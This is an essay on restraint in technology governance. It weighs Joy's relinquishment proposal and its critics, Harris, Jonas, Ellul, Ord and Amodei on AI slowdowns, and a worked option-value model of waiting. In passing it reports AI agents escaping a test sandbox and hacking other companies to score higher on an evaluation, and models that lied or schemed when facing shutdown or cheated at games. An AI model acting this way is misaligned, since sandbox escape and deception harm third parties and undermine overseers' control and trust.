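# Restraint in technology governance: whether holding a technology back can be a form of maturity

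## What counts as restraint

Restraint in technology governance is a deliberate choice to slow, limit or forgo a technology that one could develop or deploy. In the clearest case, a company or state could build or release a technology and expects to gain from doing so, but holds back. Some writers see such a choice as a sign of maturity, while others see it as a damaging mistake or an advantage for the least careful rival. People argued about this before modern AI, over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and biological weapons.

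The question of restraint has returned in late 2026 because people who build frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems, have begun to ask for it. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories of a joint statement wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI, in case slowing ever became necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him publicly, according to *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Digital Journal, 2026). By November, the debate had moved from slowing AI to stopping it. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) recorded the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calling for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak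 objecting that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

### The forms it takes

Restraint comes in degrees. The mildest is staged release, in which a developer releases a finished product gradually. For example, a few hundred testers might use a new model for some months before the public does. Pacing slows development without stopping it. Amodei proposes it for AI and writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

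A moratorium is an agreed halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The signatories of the open letter described in Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, wanted one on "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable. Limits on certain uses ban some applications of a technology and allow the rest. For example, regulators allow doctors to prescribe thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects, but not to women who are or could become pregnant. Relinquishment means giving up a technology entirely and permanently, as the United States did with biological weapons.

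The ranking is rough. A rule against one use ranks above a moratorium on a whole field only because the rule has no end date, even though the moratorium stops more while it lasts.

Most of these measures can apply either to development (research and building) or to deployment (putting the technology into use). In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold indefinitely from the development, "or at least deployment", of a technology. This report also counts temporary measures, such as a two-year pause, but Maas's wording brings out that deployment is easier to give up. Rules for deployment are also easier to write. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* drew the contrast for AI. A rule on the product would forbid a company to publish a model that tells people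 to commit crimes. A rule on the research would require that no model good at doing so exist at any point in training. The commenter granted that the research rule might be hard to formalise.

A rule that covers only deployment can come too late. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents it was testing had broken out of their sealed environment, got onto the internet and entered the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Because the harm happened during testing, a rule about what customers may buy would not have prevented it.

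Restraint can also be divided into unilateral restraint, where one actor holds back whatever its rivals do, and collective restraint, where several hold back together through agreement, law or enforcement. In Verfassungsblog, Maas describes sceptics' view that a single actor will not hold back from AI because the advantages of having it are too strong, and that a group will not because a global ban is so hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce.

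### Restraint, inability and indifference

Not building something counts as restraint only if the actor could have built it and had reason to. Most things that nobody builds do not meet this test. A project that its backers dropped because it cost too much, did not work or interested nobody does not count, and neither does an invention that no one had thought of. Maas's survey of candidate cases includes the flying shuttle, a device for carrying thread across the loom, which appeared in 1733 after weavers had worked without it for five thousand years. But if nobody had thought of it before then, weavers did not choose to go without it.

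The first half of the test, that the actor could have gone ahead, has a precedent in the philosophy of action. Georg Henrik von Wright, whose St Andrews lectures became the book *Norm and Action*, argued in the chapter Gifford Archives reproduces as *Act and Ability* that forbearing is more than not doing something. Someone who cannot reach a window, for example, does not forbear from opening it. The summary in Gifford Archives' *Norm and Action* traces the idea to his distinction between acting and being able to act.

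Von Wright also described suppression, the act of keeping a state of affairs from coming about. Holding a door shut counts as suppression only if the door would otherwise open, for instance because a spring is pushing it. A moratorium that a government imposes on others looks like suppression, but even a strict one prevents nothing if the technology would have stalled anyway.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* nearly matches the second half, the reason to go ahead. It collects cases where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. These may be ethical concerns, risks to people with no recourse, or even risks the decision-maker does not believe in. The researchers try to record how much value the actor gave up. The first entry in AI Impacts' *Incentivized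 technologies not pursued* is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, which the group values at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

AI Impacts' standard is stricter than the test above because it excludes anyone who holds back for their own safety. That seems too strict here. A state that gives up a weapon because it fears one day facing it could still have chosen otherwise. Self-interested restraint therefore still counts, although it is weaker evidence of moral growth. Frontier AI developers have reason to go ahead, because slowing down runs counter to their business goals while they compete with one another, as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) noted.

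The part of the test that concerns motive is hard to apply. Some time before April 2000, the American agricultural company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, which yield a crop whose own seed will not grow, so that farmers must buy again each year. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, mention the decision alongside protests in poorer countries against another firm's patents and consumer boycotts of modified food. Monsanto's managers may have come to think the product was wrong, or feared for the sales of everything else they made. Or they may have concluded that the research would not pay, in which case there was no temptation to resist. The boycotts make the motive even harder to identify, because a boycott works by reducing the expected gain, so a decision that starts as restraint under pressure can end as an ordinary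 calculation of profit. The fact that the research stopped is consistent with all of these explanations.

Maas warns that when a state gives up a promising technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to develop it. Calls for restraint can also meet with suspicion when they are made. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by EconoTimes, asked whether the September call to slow AI was a safety pause or a strategic retreat.

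### Joy's proposal of relinquishment

Much of the present argument goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He thought such machines might be possible by 2030.

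Self-replication frightened Joy most. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered microbe or a molecular machine that copies itself can spread from a single release. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale work. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons.

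Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He thought emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow those who left. On defence, he cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke's view of the Reagan administration's planned shield against Soviet missiles. Clarke said that local defences might, at vast expense, let through only a few percent of missiles, but that a national umbrella was nonsense. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had suggested an active shield of tiny machines that would work as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a system from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere. He also argued that shields against genetic engineering and robotics could not be ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to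 guard against.

Joy's remaining option was "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which goes much further than pacing or staged release. He wanted some research not to happen at all, because ideas, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined and anyone can copy them.

Joy's evidence that people are capable of such restraint was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. According to Joy, the United States reasoned that these weapons take enormous effort to create but little to duplicate, so a programme would eventually arm rogue states and terrorists. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 then turned one country's choice into a collective one. On Joy's account, the case meets the test for restraint, since the United States could have carried on and had military reasons to.

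This precedent fits Joy's proposal less well. Anthrax has no consumer market, whereas Joy expected the new technologies to be very profitable, and he admitted that their commercial and military uses are hard to separate. He wrote that verification becomes more difficult as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Inspectors would have to operate on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report breaches. Hodak's remark about a surveillance state, made 26 years later, concerns the same difficulty.

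### The replies to Joy

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, shared his view of the dangers. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) even accepted relinquishment "at the right level", but the two disagreed about how broad that level should be. Kurzweil argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because miniaturisation leads to it in a great many separate projects, and that a broad ban would push the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible. He did endorse narrow bans, for example on machines able to replicate in a natural environment, and he liked a design in which replicators must get their instructions from a secure central server.

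Kurzweil was also more hopeful about shields. He pointed to computer viruses, which also replicate themselves, and estimated that the damage they do is much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. To the objection that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, he answered that a lethal replicator would provoke a far more intense response. It might, but as Clarke argued about missiles, a defence that lets a few intruders through may not be good enough against a plague, even if it is for office computers.

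The philosopher Max More was harsher, calling relinquishment both unworkable and unethical in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000). He argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that promised cures and military strength, and that the careless would also ignore Kurzweil's narrow bans, so "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament". He thought open societies should speed up and build defences as they went. If the technologies were held back, he wrote, billions would go on dying of diseases they could treat. More traced part of the disagreement to values, and said that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, mere survival would not be enough for him.

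Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. According to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars have been, on balance, good or bad for society. If people cannot answer that question about an old invention, they can hardly answer it about a future one. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to confidently banning a technology and confidently allowing it.

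Brown and Duguid thought Joy had left society out of his account. Forecasters in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear plant for every house, but protesters, regulators, antiproliferation treaties and worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed nuclear development "to a crawl" without anyone having to relinquish the field. Brown and Duguid expected similar forces, including warnings like Joy's, to act on the technologies he wrote about. This is a strong reply to the belief that technology is unstoppable, but it leaves open whether these forces will slow the right technologies, or slow them soon enough. Their reassurance about machines has also dated badly. In 2000 they judged computer science about as far as it had ever been from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old, but in 2026 AI agents were breaking into companies on their own initiative.

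Exchanges like this one involve four positions. Some people hold that the ability to leave a technology alone is part of wisdom, and that a society which has it has grown up. Others value slowness because it gives a society time to learn what a technology does before the harm is irreversible. The third position, which More expresses in his complaint about the sick and dying, is that holding back does more harm than it prevents. The fourth is his warning about disarmament, that whoever holds back alone gives the lead to someone less careful.

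## The view that restraint is part of wisdom

The idea that a wise person can leave things alone is ancient. Tristan Harris, a technologist who warned about social media before turning to AI, restated it in plain modern terms in an April 2025 TED talk, which he published as *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025).

### Harris's argument

Harris begins by distinguishing the possible, what a technology could do for people, from the probable, what it will do given the incentives of the companies that build it. Social media could have given everyone a voice. But the companies earned money by holding attention, and Harris says it was obvious to him in 2017 that this would reward addiction, distraction and political division. He blames those incentives for the anxiety of young people today, although researchers still dispute how much of it social media caused.

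Harris thinks AI makes far more possible, because an advance in general intelligence speeds up every field at once, while an advance in biotechnology does nothing for rocketry. He asks the audience to imagine a new country of a million Nobel-level geniuses who never sleep. By comparison, the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, had about fifty such people for about five years.

The probable outcome depends partly on who holds this power. Under the arrangement Harris calls "Let It Rip", developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and every business and sixteen-year-old can use the latest system. He expects chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud and hacking, and dangerous new uses of biology. Under "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or a state keep the technology to themselves. Harris expects dystopia, because nobody can be trusted with so much more power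 than everyone else, and an authoritarian state could use the technology to watch its whole population. He wants a narrow path between the two, on which power comes with matching responsibility at every level.

Both arrangements assume that someone can control the AI. Harris doubts this, citing models that lied and schemed when told they would be shut down, or cheated when losing a game. Yet companies were releasing AI faster than any earlier technology. He calls this insane, and thinks people in China or France would agree if they saw the same facts.

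Harris thinks people carry on with the race because many of them believe it is inevitable. He argues that it is difficult to stop but not inevitable, since the laws of physics would not make AI arrive in this way if nobody on Earth wanted it to. People who believe in inevitability stop looking for another path, which helps to make the belief true. Harris proposes common knowledge as the remedy. Once everyone knows that everyone knows the path is insane, he says, the rational choice is to coordinate on a different one. He cites the nuclear test ban, limits on editing the human germ line and the rescue of the ozone layer as precedents, but grants that AI is much harder.

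Harris connects restraint with wisdom only near the end of his talk. He says that every spiritual tradition includes restraint in its definition of wisdom, and that "restraint is a central feature of what it means to be wise." He describes AI as humanity's invitation to step into its "technological maturity".

The earlier steps do not depend on that claim. They concern incentives and coordination, so someone with no interest in wisdom could accept them all. The step about common knowledge is probably the weakest. If two companies would each gladly go slowly as long as the other did, they need only reassurance, and common knowledge might provide it. But if each would rather race while the other goes slowly, each still has a reason to race even when both agree that the race is insane. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and most people who call the AI race inevitable have it in mind.

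Harris's practical proposals are also milder than his language, and none is a moratorium. He suggests restricting manipulative AI companions for children, making developers liable for their products and protecting whistleblowers. These measures resemble the limits that regulators already place on particular uses of drugs.

### Why restrained cultures lose

Harris speaks as if a society could find the wisdom it needs once it saw its situation clearly. The social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger is less sure that wisdom would survive competition. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a conversation with the educator and podcaster Nate Hagens, he asks what must "guide, direct, bind intelligence" so that it serves sustainable and desirable ends.

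Schmachtenberger uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to achieve goals. He attributes the problems humans have caused to people becoming better at achieving goals without becoming better at choosing them. A narrow goal serves a few people, a short period or a single measure. His example is an organisation that fights world hunger and whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. It can raise that number with fertilisers and pesticides that create dead zones in the ocean and kill pollinators. The staff can do this without meaning any harm, because they are working to the measure they were given. The more capable they become, the more they can harm whatever the measure leaves out. If this is right, AI could make things worse just by being good at what people ask of it.

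Hagens suggests that the difference between narrow and wide goals may be the difference between intelligence and wisdom. He then asks whether a culture with narrow goals would beat one with wide goals.

Schmachtenberger thinks it often will, and offers the plough as a thought experiment. To plough with an ox, people had to castrate a bull and drive it with a whip. A people who believed in the spirit of the buffalo might refuse. They would go without the extra food, their population would grow more slowly, and they would fare worse in hard winters and in wars. Once a technology gives its users a competitive advantage, he says, it becomes "obligate", because whoever declines it loses. He does not think winning makes the winners better. China's takeover of Tibet did not show that Tibetan culture had given its people a less fulfilling life.

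Schmachtenberger therefore calls it naive to simply reject technology. A group that does so may be choosing what is right in itself, but it ensures that it will have no influence on what happens next. Harris asks people to see that the path is bad, but Schmachtenberger's examples suggest that restraint must also bind the rivals of those who see this, which is much harder to arrange.

### Jonas, Ellul and Vallor

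Philosophers had worked out stricter versions of the view long before modern AI. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older systems of ethics could focus on neighbours and immediate effects because people had little power over anything further away. Modern technology affects the whole biosphere and people not yet born, and its users can do far more than they can foresee. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative: act so that the effects of what you do are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

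Forecasts about new technologies usually conflict, so Jonas added a rule that people should give the forecast of doom more weight than the forecast of bliss. He argued that people may gamble with what is theirs, but nobody has the right to stake the existence of humanity, whatever the prize. The rule therefore doesn't depend on doom being more likely. He also thought fear was useful, because people often learn what they value by imagining its loss.

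The rule is hard to apply when there is a forecast of doom on both sides. A society that gives up a branch of biology might avoid an engineered plague, or it might lack the cure for a natural one. If every imaginable disaster counts, the rule forbids both going ahead and holding back. Someone defending Jonas could limit it to well-evidenced threats to humanity's existence, and then compare the worst credible outcome of each choice. That seems faithful to his concerns, but the rule would then be much narrower and would no longer cover a case like Monsanto's sterile seeds.

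Jacques Ellul, a French jurist, sociologist and Protestant thinker, objected to "technique", the organisation of everything around efficient methods. Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, explains Ellul's alternative, an ethics of "non-power". Non-power means having the capacity to do something and choosing not to use it, whereas powerlessness means lacking that capacity. Von Wright made much the same distinction between forbearing and merely not acting, but Ellul found his model in the Gospels, where Jesus could have called on legions of angels at his arrest and did not.

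Rognon contrasts non-power with a maxim of the physicist Dennis Gabor: "Whatever can be technically realized will be realized." J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, described the same tendency from experience. He said, in a remark collected in *Three Quotes on Transformative Technology*, that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Someone practising non-power would leave some innovations alone when their effects are uncertain. Rognon's everyday examples include driving more slowly and refusing to compete at work.

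Ellul also refused to defend restraint by its results. He thought some advocates of non-violence had made the mistake of recommending it because it works, which leaves them no reason to stick to it when violence works better. He believed this was why violent wings so often take over non-violent movements. He accepted that non-power was inefficient but called it "good, just and true".

This is close to the attitude that Schmachtenberger calls naive. Ellul could reply that Schmachtenberger is judging the matter by efficiency. But Ellul was not consistent either, since Rognon reports that he also declared that "only non-power has a chance to save the world", which is a claim about results. Non-power makes sense as a way for one person to live, especially a person who shares Ellul's faith. It is harder to accept from a government, which would have to tell millions of people with other beliefs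 that the consequences for them were irrelevant.

Shannon Vallor's version is easier for a secular reader to accept. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argues that people cannot foresee enough to write good rules for every emerging technology, so they need character that copes well with surprises. Drawing on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics, she lists twelve "technomoral" virtues, including self-control. By this she mainly means being able to choose, and ideally coming to want, the goods that contribute most to a flourishing life when technology puts so many others within reach, rather than abstaining. Someone with this virtue might take up a new device eagerly. But a legislator could agree with all of this and still not know whether to permit a particular product.

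In his encyclical *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis criticised the belief that every increase in power is an increase in progress. *Three Quotes on Transformative Technology* reproduces the passage. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

### Is restraint in every definition of wisdom?

A single counterexample would refute Harris's claim about the spiritual traditions. Aristotle was a philosopher, not a spiritual teacher, but he is a good place to start because he discussed both wisdom and restraint at length.

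In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes temperance as the right attitude to bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex. He says it preserves practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live, because pleasure and pain can distort a person's view of what is worth pursuing. He also distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, good or bad. Schmachtenberger's complaint about intelligence is very similar.

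This supports Harris only in part, because for Aristotle restraint protects wisdom but is not the whole of it, and a person can also have too little appetite for pleasure. He also distinguishes the temperate person, who does not want the excess, from the merely self-controlled person, who wants it and resists. A company that wants to release a model but holds back would be self-controlled, which Aristotle ranked below temperance. On his view, a fully mature developer would no longer be tempted.

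A verse in the Dhammapada, an early collection of Buddhist sayings, supports Harris more directly. In it, the wise use effort, heedfulness, restraint and self-mastery to make themselves an island that no flood can overwhelm. But Buddhist teachers usually explain wisdom itself as insight into how things are, for instance that nothing lasts. Moral restraint is a separate part of the path, and it prepares the mind for that insight.

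The closest example of technological restraint is a story in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. A disciple of Confucius meets an old gardener who is carrying water from a well in a jar, and tells him about a device that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener replies that people who use machines end up with the hearts of machines. He says he already knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it. He could use the device and would benefit from it, so his refusal is restraint in the full sense.

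The counterexample comes from the Confucian *Analects*. In one passage, a student asks about wisdom and Confucius answers that it is to know people, without mentioning restraint. Elsewhere he praises those who master themselves and return to proper conduct, but there he is explaining humaneness, a different virtue.

Harris's statement is therefore false as a claim about definitions. A weaker claim, that the traditions expect wise people to be able to restrain themselves, fits all of these texts and is probably all he needs. But most of the passages are about one person's desires, and he would need a further argument to get from a person who eats moderately to a civilisation that limits a technology.

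### The adolescent species

One way to bridge that gap is to treat humanity as a single person who is still growing up. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". In an excerpt published by the World Economic Forum (2020), he compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species survives for around a million years, and humanity is about 200,000 years old, which would make it sixteen in a human life of eighty years.

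Humanity's age in these comparisons depends on what it is measured against. In the introduction to the book, Ord considers the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth will remain habitable, and places humanity in its "earliest infancy". The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The exact age therefore proves little, but these comparisons all express the worry that humanity's strength has outpaced its judgement.

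Real adolescents have advantages that humanity lacks. They usually grow up without having to decide to, and adults catch some of their mistakes. Harris makes the second point himself when he says that there is no secret room of adults. Adolescents also tend to survive the mistakes they learn from, whereas Ord is concerned with mistakes from which humanity could never recover. These differences strengthen the case for care, and they make the word "adolescence" a little too comforting, because it suggests that adulthood comes next.

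The comparison doesn't settle whether to hold back, either. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei recalled a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". He doubted that human institutions were mature enough for the power that AI was about to give them. Yet he also called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He argued that the method for building it was simple, that other companies would build it nearly as fast if one held back, and that authoritarian states would keep going if democracies stopped. He thought AI could be slowed slightly at most, if democracies kept advanced chips from their rivals and used their lead to build more carefully.

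By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies during testing. He still defended rejecting the pause proposed in 2023, writing that studying the risks on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he added that people are less likely to lose control of a model if its developers will withhold it at signs of trouble, either by choice or because a rule requires it. Throughout the year he thought humanity was facing a test of maturity, but he changed his mind about what passing it required because the facts had changed.

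### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. A version that most of them could accept might go as follows:

1. Some technologies give people the power to do vast and irreversible harm.
2. If people simply follow their incentives, they will use this power for narrow goals, and the harm becomes likely.
3. Wisdom is the ability to direct power towards good ends, over the long term and for everyone affected.
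4. Nobody can direct power well without being able to leave some of it unused.
5. So a wise civilisation must be capable of restraint.
6. Holding back a particular technology now would do more good than harm.
7. So a wise civilisation would hold that technology back now.

Premise 4 seems hard to deny, since someone who does everything they can do isn't directing their power at all. Premise 2 is an empirical claim that will be truer of some technologies than of others. The conclusion in 5 also assumes that a civilisation is the kind of thing that can be wise.

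A 1983 essay by Jacques Ellul, excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics*, gives a reason to doubt that a civilisation can have a virtue. Ellul complained that people who want humanity to master technique never specify which human beings are supposed to do it. In his view, politicians can't grasp it, specialists each understand a tiny part, and "Councils of the Wise" mostly demonstrate their own importance. Worse, he argued, technique has already shaped the people who are meant to master it, from how they learn to cross the street to the jobs they train for.

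In the World Economic Forum excerpt, Ord replies that people already talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities, although the members of both disagree and compete. But a company has a board and a country has a government, and humanity has neither. A better reply is to use a less demanding definition of "virtue". If any mechanic at an airline can ground an aircraft, and managers back the decision even on a busy day, it seems fair to call the airline careful, whatever its individual employees are like. Its procedures reliably produce careful behaviour even when carelessness would be profitable. A civilisation could be restrained in the same way if its laws, treaties and professional habits reliably held even when someone had a strong reason to break them.

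This reply creates a problem for people who see maturity in particular acts of restraint. A virtue is a settled disposition, so one cancelled project, or one treaty signed when conditions were favorable, is weak evidence of it. The reply also implies that humanity could become more mature without anyone becoming a better person, and Ellul, for one, would probably not have called that an ethics.

The argument does not show that a given act of restraint is wise, because 7 depends on 6, which is not about wisdom. Good surgeons sometimes decide not to operate, but that is no reason to think that a particular patient should go without an operation. Someone who wants to hold back a technology has to show what the delay would achieve and what would be lost by it. Amodei, for example, judged the same measure pointless in 2023 and urgent in 2026.

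Defenders of the view can answer that the general point still matters when the evidence is unclear. If Harris is right about the incentives, the people who decide whether to release AI are under pressure only to release it, so they will tend to find reasons to go ahead. A developer that has never held anything back should probably suspect its own judgement. Jonas's rule can also help when only one of the possible mistakes is irreversible, by favouring holding back unless there is good enough evidence for going ahead.

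**How does restraint differ from timidity?** The two can look identical from the outside. Aristotle also counted courage as a virtue, and placed it between cowardice and rashness. In his account, cowards fear the wrong things, or fear the right things too much. Vallor includes courage among her twelve virtues and treats it as intelligent fear and hope about technology. Someone who refused or accepted every new technology would fail by that standard.

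Some dangers also call for speed. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, remarked that a barely adolescent species would have to do more than restrain itself from falling off a cliff. He mentioned Ord's distinction between state risks and transition risks. State risks, such as those from asteroids, last as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, so it should leave that condition as fast as possible. Transition risks come from the change to something new, and humanity should manage those at a pace it can sustain. A society that was slow to build a defence against asteroids would therefore not be showing wisdom.

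The best reply is that restraint, unlike timidity, depends on reasons. A restrained company could say what would make it go ahead, and then do so, while a timid one would keep finding grounds for delay after the danger had passed. Holding back can also take courage. Harris mentions whistleblowers at AI companies who gave up millions of dollars in stock options to warn the public. But a company can write down its conditions and then change them once they are met, so outsiders may have to wait for a decision that requires a sacrifice before they can tell whether the company is restrained or timid.

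## The view that slowing down lets a society learn in time

Some people favour restraint because they think a society usually understands a technology only after some experience of it. In their view, slowing down gives people time to find out what the technology does while they can still change course. They can believe this without having an opinion on whether restraint is a virtue, and they may want the technology as much as anyone else.

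### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. When cars were new, for example, a government could have steered its towns towards other transport fairly cheaply, but nobody knew how much smog and how many road deaths cars would cause. Those harms are now well known, but many suburbs hardly function without cars.

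Genus and Stirling say in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers have cited the dilemma far more often than they have engaged with the rest of Collingridge's work. Collingridge put little faith in forecasts. He wanted decision-makers to assume that they would make mistakes, and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. He saw long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and his case studies included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. A power system made of many small units gives up some economies of scale, but its owners can change it piece by piece.

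Slowing down fits this advice because it lengthens the period in which change is easy. That helps only if people learn in the meantime, and Collingridge saw several ways they might not. Competitors tend to perfect the same design instead of trying others, and experts can become dogmatic. Genus and Stirling mention the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined the official threshold for safe exposure. The threshold was wrong, and more years of research under the same authority might not have corrected it.

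AI is a mixed case by Collingridge's standard. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have tended to manage risks better when they understood what caused the harm, when they could build precautions into equipment and routines, or when the risk came from research itself. They have had more trouble with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities and with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention. AI fits both of these harder categories, although the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing was a risk that came from research itself.

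### What a year's wait is worth

Economists have worked out when it is better to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed decisions to develop natural land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain very valuable genetic information. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with keeping it for ever, and leaves out keeping it for now and deciding later. Option value is the value of keeping that choice open until the owner knows more.

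Suppose a technology has a 0.8 probability of being good, in which case it yields a benefit of 10 a year until it becomes obsolete ten years from now. Otherwise it does irreversible harm of 300. Deploying it now has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 100 = 80 and an expected harm of 0.2 × 300 = 60, which leaves a net expected benefit of 20. A government that had to make a final decision today should deploy it.

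Now suppose that the government can wait a year, and that researchers would expose a bad technology during that year with probability *q*. A good technology would have nine useful years left, so the expected benefit falls to 0.8 × 90 = 72. The expected harm falls to 60(1 − *q*), because the government cancels any technology that researchers expose. Waiting is therefore worth 72 − 60(1 − *q*) = 12 + 60*q*. This exceeds 20 once *q* is above 8/60, or about 0.13, so waiting would be better even if researchers missed five out of six bad technologies.

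Waiting gives up the first year's expected benefit of 8 but saves 60*q*. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, treats this saving as a kind of tax on early development, which must bring enough benefit to cover it. The tax equals the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would later want to undo the decision but could not. The government is comparing only averages, so the case for waiting does not depend on its disliking risk.

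If only use reveals the harm, *q* is zero. Waiting is then worth 12, and the government has given up 8 without learning anything. The OECD chapter makes the same point about cases where time cannot resolve the ignorance.

It therefore matters what stops during the wait. If a government delays only deployment, researchers can keep testing the finished product, so *q* may be high. If it also halts research, *q* may be close to zero. This is partly why Amodei could reject a pause in 2023 and call for a slowdown in 2026, when there was more to learn from the models.

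The example also limits how long to wait. Suppose that each year of study exposes half of the bad technologies that earlier study missed:

| Years waited | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 72 | 30 | 42 |
| 2 | 64 | 15 | 49 |
| 3 | 56 | 7.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 48 | 3.75 | 44.25 |

A two-year moratorium is best. A third year would prevent another 7.5 units of expected harm but forgo another 8 units of benefits. Someone who wants to extend a moratorium has to show that society will learn enough in the next year, not just that it did in the last one.

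False alarms make waiting less attractive. If a year of study would lead a society to wrongly reject one in ten good technologies, waiting is worth only 4.8 + 60*q*, and *q* has to exceed about 0.25 for waiting to be the better choice.

The example also favors waiting because it treats deployment as the only irreversible step. Delay can cause irreversible harm too, so option value can be a reason to act sooner. The OECD chapter discusses people who wanted to postpone controls on global warming until the science improved. They were right that society could not recover money spent on controls, but the warming and its damage could also become irreversible in the meantime. Similarly, some patients die while a cure is delayed, and Nick Bostrom includes such deaths in his model of when to launch superintelligence.

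There are few estimates from real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A similar estimate for AI would depend on guesses about the probability and size of the harm, so the example helps identify what people need to argue about but doesn't settle the argument.

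Most decisions also allow options between deploying everything and deploying nothing. Graham-Tomasi shows that when an owner can develop any share of the land, the prospect of learning more is a reason to develop less at first, but not necessarily none, which is closer to pacing than to a moratorium.

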